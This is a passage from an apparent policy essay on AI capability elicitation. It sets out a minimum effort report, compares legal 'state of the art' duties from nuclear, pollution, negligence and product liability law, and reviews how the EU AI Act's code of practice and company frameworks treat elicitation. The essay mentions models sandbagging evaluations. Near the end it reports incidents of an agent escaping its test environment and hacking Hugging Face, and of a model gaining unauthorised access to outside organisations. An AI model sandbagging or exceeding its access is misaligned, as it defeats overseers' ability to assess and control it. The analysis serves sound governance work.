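None of these entries covers how long the staff worked on elicitation or how experienced they were, and the institute's later ratings don't either. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies, with elicitation as one of six indicators under risk assessment. The index credits Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in its tests for scheming and for automating AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade given. The experts chose their own weights, so the grade doesn't show how much elicitation counted.

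### A minimum effort report

A report that let readers compare two negative claims would need at least the following:

1. **Access.** The exact version of the model, who hosted it, whether it could refuse, and whether evaluators could fine-tune it and read its reasoning.
2. **People.** How many worked on elicitation, what experience they had, and how much of a known hidden ability the same team recovered from a test model.
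3. **Time.** The hours worked and the dates on which access began and ended.
4. **Methods.** Everything the team tried, including what it discarded and any scaffold it borrowed.
5. **Computing.** The tokens and training used, with practice and final testing listed separately.
6. **Agents.** Which model did any automated eliciting, on what budget, and whether the final version still used the model under test.
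7. **Interests.** Who paid for the work, and what the evaluators could not publish.

Current guidance already covers much of this. The network's document includes most of the settings and methods. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), adds conflicts of interest to its minimum list. ISED also thinks evaluators should not publish adversarial methods that would help an attacker. It suggests varying the detail by audience, so a regulator might see the full log of methods while the public sees a summary.

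The entry on people is the hardest to write honestly, since almost any team can describe itself as experienced. A team's result on a password-locked model is better evidence of skill than a list of qualifications, and it would also reveal if a skilled team was poor at the kind of task in question.

With such reports, the regulator could see that Team A had better access, more experience and more time than Team B for the same money, and could discount Team B's negative result. The comparison is less clear when each team has some advantage over the other. A third team might have Team A's access but only five days, and a fourth might have six months but no fine-tuning. Without a common unit, the regulator can rank two efforts only if one is at least as good as the other in every respect.

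The same applies to a developer that claims to have done more than an attacker would. If it stops after a month, it hasn't outdone a state agency that could work on a stolen model for years, even if the developer spends more money and hires better engineers.

Even a complete report covers only the work that somebody did. Palisade could have filled in every entry for its Claude Code agent before Cyber Apocalypse, including a joint top score from the week before, and the agent would still have solved only five of the 62 challenges. CAI solved 20. Its makers had asked to join the opening event on their own initiative, after none of the nine hacking startups that Palisade invited took part.

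## How the law ties duties to the best methods of the day

No regulator can expect evaluators to try a method nobody has thought of, but a regulator could expect them to try the best methods of the day. Legislators and courts have imposed such duties on other industries since the nineteenth century. Safety equipment for reactors, chemical works and tugboats keeps improving, so a statute that names a particular device soon goes out of date. Legislators therefore often refer to current technique in general terms and leave an agency or a court to work out what that means.

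These duties differ in who sets the standard, which date counts, whether cost is an excuse, and what happens to earlier decisions when methods improve. Most of them concern equipment that prevents harm, such as filters. Elicitation looks for danger, so it is more like a medical test, and the closest parallels are cases about a test that someone didn't run or a defect that nobody could have found.

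### Germany's three grades

German lawyers sort the law's references to technique into three grades, which differ in how widely people must already use a technique before it counts. DVGW, the technical association of the German gas and water industry, traces the scheme to a 1978 Federal Constitutional Court decision about a reactor at Kalkar, and reports that legal writers mention about forty variants of the wording in German law. In *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht und die beste verfügbare Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, Heselhaus (2024) finds the same grades in EU, Austrian and Swiss law.

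| Grade | What it covers | A rough equivalent in elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | Techniques already widespread in practice | The scaffold most evaluators use |
| State of the art | Developed techniques that a business could use at a reasonable cost, whether or not most do | A published scaffold that has worked on other models |
| State of science and technology | The newest techniques, even before anyone has tried them in operation | A method from last week's paper |

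English translators often use "state of the art" for both of the higher grades, which hides the difference in how much each grade requires.

The Constitutional Court explained the drawback of each wording. To identify the generally recognised rules, an agency only has to find out what most practising technicians think, but majority opinion lags behind the technology. A state-of-the-art standard removes that lag, but makes it harder for judges and officials to establish the facts, because they can't just count opinions.

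The lag can become so obvious that people stop following the rule as written. German building law still relies on generally recognised rules, a principle that dates from 1871. Halstenberg (2025), in *Weg von den allgemein anerkannten Regeln der Technik hin zu ingenieurmäßigen Lösungen*, argues for dropping them, because builders already largely follow the state of the art and courts often treat current technical rulebooks as if they were recognised rules.

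### The Kalkar decision

On 18 December 1972, German authorities approved the first stage of a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, authorities could license a reactor only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The appeals court thought parliament had to set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

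*Kalkar Case 1* (Kommers, 1997) translates the main passages of the court's decision. The court upheld the wording because it was open. It reasoned that rigid safety rules, if anyone could write them, would hold back technical progress and leave people less well protected as knowledge advanced. Open wording let officials keep adjusting safety measures as the science changed, which the court called "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". The court acknowledged that a vague term leaves agencies, and judges if someone sues, to decide what it means, and that everyone has to tolerate some legal uncertainty.

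The court also held that the authority must refuse the licence if a necessary precaution is not yet technically possible. Cost is no excuse at this grade either, whereas Heselhaus finds that authorities in all four legal systems consider it at the two lower grades.

A rule of this kind would be severe for AI developers. If nobody knew how to rule out sandbagging on a test of biological weapons skills, a developer could not defend itself by showing that it had used every known method. It would have to assume that its model had reached the threshold, or withhold the model.

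Even so, the court did not demand certainty. BMUV's *Constitution and Laws*, a page from Germany's environment ministry, quotes the key passage, which allows authorities to grant a licence only if current science and technology let them rule out damage in practice. Uncertainties beyond "this threshold of practical rationality" come from the limits of human knowledge, so they are inescapable and all citizens have to bear them. Lawyers call what is left the residual risk. The court wanted the probability of an accident to be lower the more serious the harm would be.

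### Must someone disprove every warning?

In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court had to decide how far a warning can be from the evidence before the state may ignore it (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). A German woman living in Zurich feared that collisions in a new particle accelerator at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. She wanted the German government to press for lower collision energies until someone had empirically refuted the warning. The court declined to take up her complaint.

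The court accepted that a disaster on that scale must be practically impossible by the standard of current science and technology. Officials have to exhaust their sources of knowledge and consider every defensible scientific view. But they may rely on what currently counts as scientifically proven, and they do not have to disprove every conceivable chain of events. If they had to, it reasoned, large-scale basic research would hardly be possible.

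A developer might borrow this reasoning to answer a critic who argues that some unknown prompt might unlock a dangerous ability. The developer could say that nobody can refute that possibility, but the critic has no evidence for it in this model.

The comparison with the black-hole case is weaker than it looks. Most of the physicists who had studied the question ruled out even the premises of the black-hole scenario, and cosmic rays had always produced similar collisions in the atmosphere without harm. In elicitation, by contrast, people have repeatedly found methods after a model's release that raised its score a great deal. The court requires the state to act where scientists discuss a catastrophe as a real possibility, or at least can't fully exclude it. A better scaffold next year is easily a possibility of that kind, but it is much less certain that it would bring a particular model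 over a threshold.

### Old licences and new knowledge

The standard a German reactor must meet can change after it is licensed. BMUV notes that licensed plants remain under continuous government supervision. Under the Atomic Energy Act, authorities can add conditions later, and they must revoke a licence if people are in considerable danger and added conditions would not remedy the danger in reasonable time. In the Kalkar case, the court put a similar duty on parliament, which may have to reconsider a policy when unexpected developments undermine the basis for it.

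*A Farewell to Residual Risk* (Kersten 2012), a legal study of Germany's response to the Fukushima accident, explains how parliament used that power. The original licences set no limit on a plant's working life. In 2002 the government and the energy companies agreed to cap the companies' remaining nuclear output, and in 2010 parliament raised the cap. In 2011, after Fukushima, it gave each reactor a closing date, and eight closed as soon as the law took effect.

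An ethics commission that advised the government found that Fukushima had not changed the risks, but had made more people see that such accidents were real, not hypothetical. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) describe the 2011 law as mostly compatible with the constitution, though the court found the energy companies entitled to compensation for some of their losses. A state that relies on a moving standard can therefore take back an approval, but it may have to pay compensation if its reason is not a new technical finding.

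The reactor at Kalkar never went into operation. The site is now an amusement park.

### A published list in the European Union

Germany leaves it to the licensing authority to work out the newest science for each plant. EU law on industrial pollution centralizes more of that work. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, steelworks, chemical plants, large pig farms and many other sites need a permit, and authorities must base the permit's conditions on the best available techniques.

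"Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. A technique is "available" if it is developed enough for the industry to use under economically and technically viable conditions and the operator can reasonably obtain it, even if no plant in the operator's country uses it. A cement works in Portugal therefore can't ignore a filter just because only Japanese plants have installed it.

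The European Commission sets the standard. Its staff in Seville collect data from member states, companies and environmental groups, and write a reference document for each sector. The Commission then adopts each document's conclusions as a binding decision, which usually includes the range of emissions that plants achieve with the best available techniques. The documents also list emerging techniques, which might do better once someone develops them commercially.

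Heselhaus describes the published conclusions as both a snapshot of the state of the art and a binding minimum. The duty keeps changing between publications. Officials issuing a permit can start from the published text and check only for what has changed since.

Cost matters both in deciding whether a technique is available and when a particular plant asks for an exception. An authority may set a looser limit if the plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate to the environmental benefit. A 2024 revision tightens the rules by requiring authorities to set the strictest limits within the range that the plant can achieve.

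When the Commission publishes new conclusions on a plant's main activity, the authority has four years to review the permit and make sure the plant complies. The Commission aims to revise each reference document within eight years. If a better filter appears just after one edition, a plant might not have to match it for about twelve years, even if everyone keeps to the timetable.

That is longer than large language models have existed. New elicitation methods can appear quickly. CodeT, for example, came out four months after the code-writing model it improved. A reference document for elicitation would have to be revised several times a year to be useful, and the Seville procedure, with its rounds of data collection and consultation, is too slow for that.

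Heselhaus argues that a technique becomes part of the duty because it adds protection, not because it is new. Applied to elicitation, this would keep such a document shorter, since a new scaffold would belong on the list only if it draws more capability out of some models than the old one. Someone would still have to test both scaffolds to find out.

### Two American timetables

Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national discharge limits for each industry, based on the "best available technology economically achievable". A plant may use any equipment that meets the limits. A federal appeals court confirmed in 1989 that the EPA can use the single best-performing plant in an industry as its model, so an industry can't defend itself by showing that nearly all its plants perform worse.

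The EPA has to consider what the limits would cost and whether the industry can afford them. It does not have to show that the benefits outweigh the costs, as the Supreme Court explained in *EPA v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980). Congress requires the agency to review the limits at least every five years, and a discharge permit lasts no more than five years, so a plant must regularly renew its permit under the current limits.

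This system works only if the agency keeps its standards up to date. The EPA set limits for steam-electric power plants in 1982 and made no major revision until 2015, though the duty to use the best technology applied throughout. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down part of the new rule because the agency had again chosen settling ponds as the best available technology for some kinds of wastewater, despite its own evidence that they worked poorly.

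Air permits work differently. Under the Clean Air Act, a company that wants to build a major new source of pollution in an area with fairly clean air must install the best available control technology. The permitting authority decides what that is for each plant, taking account of energy, environmental and economic effects. In a draft manual from 1990, the EPA set out a method that many authorities still use:

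1. List every available control technology.
2. Remove those that are technically infeasible for this plant.
3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they remove.
4. Start with the most effective and reject it only for stated energy, environmental or cost reasons.
5. Choose the most effective one that survives.

Evaluators could adapt this procedure by listing the known elicitation methods, starting with the strongest, and giving a written reason for each one they did not use. A reader could then dispute a particular omission, such as a published scaffold that the evaluators rejected as too expensive at $5,000. The ranking would be less reliable than it is for filters, since engineers can measure how much pollution a filter removes, while evaluators often can't tell which method is strongest until they have tried them on the model.

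A plant must meet the standard in force on the date of its permit. The permit normally lapses if the company doesn't start building within 18 months, which keeps companies from getting a permit now and using it much later. Once the plant is running, its owner can generally keep the original controls until a major modification that raises emissions. A plant with a 1995 permit may therefore still comply with this rule using equipment that no authority would accept for a new plant.

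Congress did this because good controls are much cheaper to build in than to add later, and because investors want to know what they will have to pay for. But it also gives owners a reason to keep old plants running.

### The tugs without radios

In March 1928, two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. An easterly gale struck off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Radio stations had broadcast weather reports that day and the day before, and other tugs on the same route had taken shelter. Neither the *Hooper* nor the *Montrose* had a working radio receiver.

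In 1932 a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable even though most tug companies did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care but never its measure, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He held that courts must decide what care requires. A suitable receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it would have greatly protected the barges.

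So the court declared the standard, after the harm, by asking what a prudent owner would have done at the time of the voyage. Cost mattered. Hand later wrote the test as a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss, a person is negligent for leaving out the precaution when:

*B* < *P* × *L*

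Suppose a university group publishes a new scaffold, and testing a model with it would cost a developer $20,000. The test has a 1% chance of revealing an ability that the developer would otherwise release and that criminals would use to cause $50 million of damage. Then *P* × *L* is $500,000, which is more than the test costs, so the developer should have run it, even if no other company would have.

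The formula is much less useful for methods that nobody has published than for the radio, which was for sale in shops. No one knows the probability that another month of searching would turn up a better method, so a court could not say whether the month was worth its cost.

The later case of *Helling v. Carey* (1974) is closer to elicitation, because the missing precaution was a test. A patient had lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her ophthalmologists had not tested for. The profession did not routinely test people under 40, since only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court cited *The T.J. Hooper* and still held the doctors liable, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Other courts have mostly treated the decision as exceptional and continue to give great weight to professional custom in medicine, partly because judges are poorly placed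 to decide which of many possible tests a doctor should have run. Judges would have the same difficulty deciding which elicitation methods a developer should have used.

New devices do not make a past voyage negligent, but the owner makes a new decision each time a ship sails without them. A developer that hosts its own model makes a similar decision with every month of continued service, and could use better methods each time. A developer that publishes a model's weights makes that decision only once, at release.

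### Defects that nobody could have discovered

European product liability law deals most directly with the limits of a search. Under a 1985 directive, a producer has to pay for damage from a defective product even if it was not at fault. The producer is not liable if it can prove that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence.

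The British government worded the defence differently in national law, allowing a producer to escape liability if a producer of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission thought this let companies rely on the ordinary practice of their industry, and took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice.

On 29 May 1997, the court held that the law judges producers against the state of scientific and technical knowledge in general, including its most advanced level, not against their industry's usual practices and safety standards. The law presumes that producers were informed of this knowledge if it was accessible when they put the product into circulation. The court dismissed the Commission's case because the Commission had not shown that British judges would read the British wording differently.

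Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who published in Chinese in a local journal that never left the region. A European producer could hardly be blamed for missing such inaccessible work, but research in an international English-language journal would count against the producer. Tesauro also thought that a single expert's warning could defeat the defence, even if most of the field disagreed.

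Applied to elicitation, the accessibility test would include only part of the method set. A scaffold that a university put online in February would count in March, even if no AI company had used it. A criminal gang's private method or a competitor's trade secret would not count. An evaluator could therefore meet this standard and still get a score well below *A(B, t)*, the best score that anyone could get.

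Courts have disagreed about risks that people know of but can't detect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge considered claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The suppliers had known that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no way to tell which bags. The judge refused the suppliers the defence because it covered only risks that could not have been discovered, and this one was already known. Two years earlier, an Amsterdam court had allowed the defence against a patient who caught HIV from blood that had passed the available tests.

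An AI developer would be in much the same position as the blood suppliers. It knows that evaluations sometimes miss abilities, but not whether they missed one in its own model. Under the English judge's reasoning, this general knowledge might be enough to defeat the defence. Whether a court would treat a dangerous ability as a defect is a separate and difficult question.

The EU adopted a new directive in October 2024. It will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive covers software, including AI systems. It keeps the development-risk defence, but a producer must now show that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on the market or while it was still within the manufacturer's control. That control can include the ability to supply software updates.

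That would matter for the model in the invented case, which was released in March and still in use in December. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the model probably stays within its control, and a method published in September would count against the developer. This is less clear for a model with public weights, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't update copies people already have.

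### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who declares the standard | Which date counts | Does cost count? | What happens when technique advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear licensing | The licensing authority, with review by courts | The licence decision, then continuing supervision | No | Authorities can add conditions or revoke the licence, and parliament may have to reconsider |
| EU best available techniques | The European Commission, sector by sector | Publication of the latest conclusions | Yes | Authorities review permits within four years of new conclusions |
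| US Clean Water Act | The EPA, industry by industry | The current EPA limits when the plant gets or renews its permit | Yes, but benefits need not outweigh it | The EPA reviews limits every five years, in principle, and permits expire |
| US air permits for new plants | The permitting authority, plant by plant | The date of the permit | Yes | Nothing, until a major modification |
| US negligence law after *The T.J. Hooper* | A court, after harm | The date of the conduct | Yes | Past conduct stays lawful, but the next voyage has to meet the new standard |
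| EU product liability | A court, after harm | When the product went on the market, and under the new directive also while the maker controls it | No | Later knowledge counts only while that control lasts |

### Choices for whoever writes the rule

A regulator that wanted a stopping criterion for elicitation could publish a list of methods or write a general clause requiring the best current ones. With a list, two teams would stop at about the same point, and a reader could check that they had. But the list would soon be out of date, and if it included the strongest methods for drawing out weapons skills, it would help people trying to misuse the model. A general clause stays current without edits, but an evaluator learns what it required only when an official or a judge decides. European rules for factories combine the two, with a published minimum and a duty to look for better methods developed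 since. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, relies mainly on a general clause.

It also matters who keeps the list. German legislators may not require people to follow whatever a private standards body publishes in future, because the body would then be making law. The same objection would apply to a list kept by AI companies or their testers, though they know the methods best.

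The choice between a fixed date and a continuing duty is harder for AI than for pollution. A factory with a 1995 permit emits about as much as it did in 1995, even if better filters now make its performance look worse. An old AI model becomes more dangerous as elicitation methods improve, because attackers can use them too. A fixed date is a tolerable compromise for a power station, but for an AI model it would leave people relying on a claim that gets less true every year. A continuing duty does little once a model's weights are public, so the regulator's only real chance to apply a standard to such a model is before release.

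Regulators also have to decide whether to require the industry's usual methods or the best methods known. Industry custom is a poor guide while AI companies have so few settled practices. Most of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison had disclosed nothing about elicitation, whereas a tug company in 1928 could at least point to an established custom. Requiring the best methods would be expensive for small companies. It might also force them to use methods so new that nobody knows how often they work, in which case a failed attempt would show little about the model. The air-permit procedure is a workable compromise because evaluators may leave out a strong method but have to defend the omission in writing.

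Someone has to bear whatever risk is left. In the Kalkar case, the court assigned it to all citizens, but only after a public authority had examined the reactor under a law that parliament had passed. An AI developer that releases a model based on its own claim that the model lacks a capability puts a similar risk on the public, often without any such decision by anyone else. Product liability puts more of the risk on the producer, which then has a reason to keep looking for defects after it has met every published requirement. Finland and Luxembourg went further and left the development-risk defence out of their national law, so producers there have had to pay even for defects that nobody could have found. But liability works through compensation, and no AI company could compensate for a pandemic. The German rule fits harms on that scale better. Under it, the authority decides in advance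 what it must practically rule out, and refuses permission if current methods can't do that.

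## The state of the art as a standard in AI rules and company policies

The European Union already regulates AI developers through a general clause whose requirements depend on the date. *Article 55* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must run and document adversarial tests.

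The EU AI Act does not specify which evaluation protocols and tools reflect the state of the art. Lawmakers chose broad wording to keep the law from going out of date, according to interface, a think tank. European standards bodies would normally supply the detail, but that can take years, so independent experts wrote a code of practice in eleven months.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission accepts adherence to the Code as a way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, but Article 55 of the Act still binds any of them that offers a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk in the EU, and they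 would have to show compliance in another way.

### What signatories promise about elicitation

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues define two levels of method in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Best practice is what providers of these models accept at a given time as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

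The phrase therefore seems to demand more here than in German law, where "state of the art" is only the middle grade. The forefront of research is closer to the top grade, which applies to nuclear reactors. A developer also can't defend itself by showing that its competitors do no more, just as the owner of the tugs without radios could not.

Appendix 3.2 applies this standard to elicitation. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that evaluators elicit too little of a model's capabilities or that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging. They can do this by adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolds and tools, and by fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

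Signatories' elicitation must also, at a minimum, match what the relevant misuse actors could do and how people will use the model. If a company plans to sell the model as a coding agent with a browser and a terminal, a test without those tools does not meet the second requirement. That requirement is the easiest part of the appendix to check, because an outsider can compare the test set-up with the product.

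The first comparison is much harder to check, because each signatory works out who the misuse actors are from its own risk scenarios. Samwald and colleagues describe a typical non-state attacker trying to steal a model as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, but they give no such figures for elicitation. If regulators applied the theft profile to elicitation, the $200,000 of work in the invented case would equal only about a fifth of the attacker's budget.

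The Code also has provisions on time, staff and access. Appendix 3.4 gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods. Those days have to cover designing, debugging and running the tests and analysing the results, so elicitation gets only part of them. Teams also need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that lower a score.

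The 20 days are a minimum, so a team whose score is still rising on day 20 can't cite the appendix as a reason to stop. The definition of elicitation comes closest to giving a stopping point, because it sets the goal as the capabilities that people can "likely" attain. Evaluators therefore don't have to find the most the model can do, but they still have to judge what is likely.

Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin to cover the remaining doubt. The margin has to allow for under-elicitation, capability gains after the assessment, and how accurate similar assessments have been. It must be "appropriate", but the measure gives no figure, so in the invented case a developer could try to defend either the five-point margin that clears the model or the seven-point margin that doesn't.

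### When a developer has to look again

Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body for these models) a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must also name foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For example, a developer could write that its explanation would no longer hold if someone published a scaffold that raises a similar model's score by more than six points.

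The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the explanation. Measure 7.6 gives five examples:

1. One of the conditions named in the report has occurred.
2. The model's capabilities have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing at the time of use.
3. People are using the model in materially different ways.
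4. The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. New developments have materially improved evaluation methods, or suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

A better elicitation method would presumably fall under the fifth example. The developer would then have a "reasonable" time to update the report, starting when it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. This is more lenient than the European Court of Justice's 1997 reading of product liability law, which presumes that a producer knows whatever is accessible. A developer that reads few papers would have fewer reasons to retest. However, the duty to keep monitoring a model after release limits the use of ignorance as an excuse, since the suggested sources include public leaderboards, software repositories and online forums.

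Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. In the invented case, where tenfold more training compute adds eight points, six months of better elicitation would raise the score from 44% to 48% at Lifland and colleagues' central estimate. At their highest estimate, the score would reach 50.4%, just over the threshold.

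Three exceptions weaken the six-month rule. A signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already considered safe.

The first exception is ambiguous when the weights stay the same and someone outside the company finds a better method. If "capabilities" means everything the weights could do under any method, nothing has changed and no update is due. If it means what people can currently get from the model, a better method changes them. The second reading fits better because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk. A company that wanted to avoid an update could still argue for the first reading.

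A new model can qualify for the third exception if it scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on simple benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The reference model can be one released before July 2025, as long as the developer knows it well and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. That older model's capabilities may never have been elicited to the Code's standard. If both models have the same unelicited ability, the comparison will not reveal it.

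For models with public weights, the duty to monitor can end while the risk continues. Signatories must be ready to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risks become unacceptable, but this does little about copies already downloaded. Samwald and colleagues also define post-release monitoring as lasting until the provider stops making the model available. A developer that took an old open model off its website would therefore have no further duty to monitor it, even though anyone with a copy could keep applying new methods to it.

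### Triggers that companies chose for themselves

Some developers' policies included dates and retesting rules before the Code existed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tied its tests to the best current scaffolds, and its later Frontier Governance Framework added safety margins. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had also explained how its safety work fits the Code, days before enforcement began.

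Anthropic's policy was more precise about when to test again. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 2.2, from May 2025, as the one in use that November. Earlier versions called for a new full assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no better measure of how much the methods had improved.

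The second trigger is a rare case of a company treating elicitation progress alone as a reason to retest. It is easy to apply because it is based on calendar time, but six months may bring several useful methods or none.

The two triggers can also miss a risk that comes from added compute and better elicitation together. Suppose the invented model's successor has 3.9 times its effective compute and comes out five months after the last assessment. Neither trigger applies, so the policy doesn't require a full assessment. But the extra compute adds about 4.7 points, and five months of better elicitation at the central rate add 3.3, which takes the score from 44% to 52%, over the threshold. A developer can avoid this by setting the warning mark well below the threshold or by adding the two kinds of progress together.

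Anthropic has since replaced that version of its policy. Its August 2026 risk report gives a cut-off date, so readers can tell which models and methods the company could have considered.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run a new round of tests with every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The second version, from February 2025, dropped both numbers in favour of regular testing. By September 2025, the company had published version 3.0.

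A company can loosen a trigger that it set for itself. The Code makes this harder to do quietly, because signatories must record how and why they changed their framework and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The framework must also be at least state of the art, and signatories must reassess it at least once a year.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now request information, demand access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission says it prefers technical discussions with providers and may use these powers when discussions are not enough.

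In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

Two incidents from the summer then became the first test of the law. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to the summary of the Euronews account in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office's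 requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing before release. Signatories of the Code accept duties throughout a model's life, including development before it goes on the market. If the lawyers are right, those duties go further than the law the Code is meant to implement, and a company could use a powerful model internally for months before Article 55 required any elicitation.

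By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions relate to elicitation only indirectly, and the Commission has not yet said publicly whether any company's elicitation was state of the art.

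The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces a regulation, in force since 10 August, on how the Commission evaluates models. The Commission can demand a model's weights and the same level of access as the provider's own staff, and the provider may not impose restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. It could therefore act as the second team that METR wanted, trying to beat the developer's score with better access than most outside evaluators get.

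Staffing will limit how often that happens. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it has to consider whether they had contracts with any provider in at least the previous twelve months. Many of the best elicitation experts probably did, because developers are the main customers for this work.

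### Who decides what the state of the art is

Under all the older laws, a designated body such as a licensing authority, an agency or a court declares the standard. The AI rules are unfinished in this respect. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to tell which measures qualify, how to settle competing claims, or when new evidence should change what regulators expect.

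In practice, the regulated companies have a large say in the standard. Best practice is by definition what providers accept, and they have most of the staff and computing power needed to develop better elicitation. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* found passages in at least five companies' documents that matched most of the measures in a draft of the safety chapter. This suggests that companies can comply, but also that the drafters built largely on what leading companies had already written down.

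European factories also have some influence on their own standard, but the Commission publishes it, so a plant's neighbours can read it. Elicitation has no such public document. Most companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison had disclosed too little for an outsider to work out even the industry's normal practice.

Eder and colleagues want the wider community of experts to determine the state of the art, so that anyone can advance it with well-supported evidence. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the same memo, gives peer review and independent reproduction as examples of such support. A method would qualify if providers could feasibly adopt it, its benefits justified its burden, and outsiders could verify the claims about it. The AI Office would assess proposals, with help from the Scientific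 Panel, and keep a register of current methods. The panel, which would settle disputes, already exists and consists of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

This would take the decision away from the companies, but it could be slow. A scaffold posted in June might wait months for another group to reproduce its results, and outsiders can't reproduce results on an unreleased model. The official state of the art will trail the best methods people are using if only verified methods count, but if unverified ones count too, developers may have to spend money on methods that don't work.

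A regulator could avoid some of the delay by requiring developers to try a new scaffold once there is reasonable evidence that it works. It could still wait until the results have been reproduced before treating a model's failure with that scaffold as evidence that the model is safe.

### Cost, dates and secrecy

The Code is stricter about cost than most of the older regimes. Signatories must put effort into assessment in proportion to the risk, and nothing in Appendix 3.2 lets them omit a method because it is expensive. Small companies may give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help, but they must meet the same elicitation standard. Eder and colleagues would weigh effectiveness against burden, as EU pollution law does, though they would accept higher costs where the risk is uncertain or elevated.

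If a regulator lets a developer skip a $2 million fine-tuning run because of the burden, nobody knows what the run would have revealed, whereas a regulator that lets a plant leave out an expensive filter knows roughly how much more the plant will emit. The developer can then make a claim only about attackers who couldn't afford such a run either, and it should say so in its report.

The Code's timing resembles that of German nuclear licensing, with a full assessment before release and a duty that continues afterwards. Under the regulation on evaluations, the Commission can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly. This suits hosted models, which a company can withdraw, better than models whose copies it has given away. Nuclear law never had to cover licensed objects that their owners no longer control, because a reactor's operator can't give away copies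 of the reactor.

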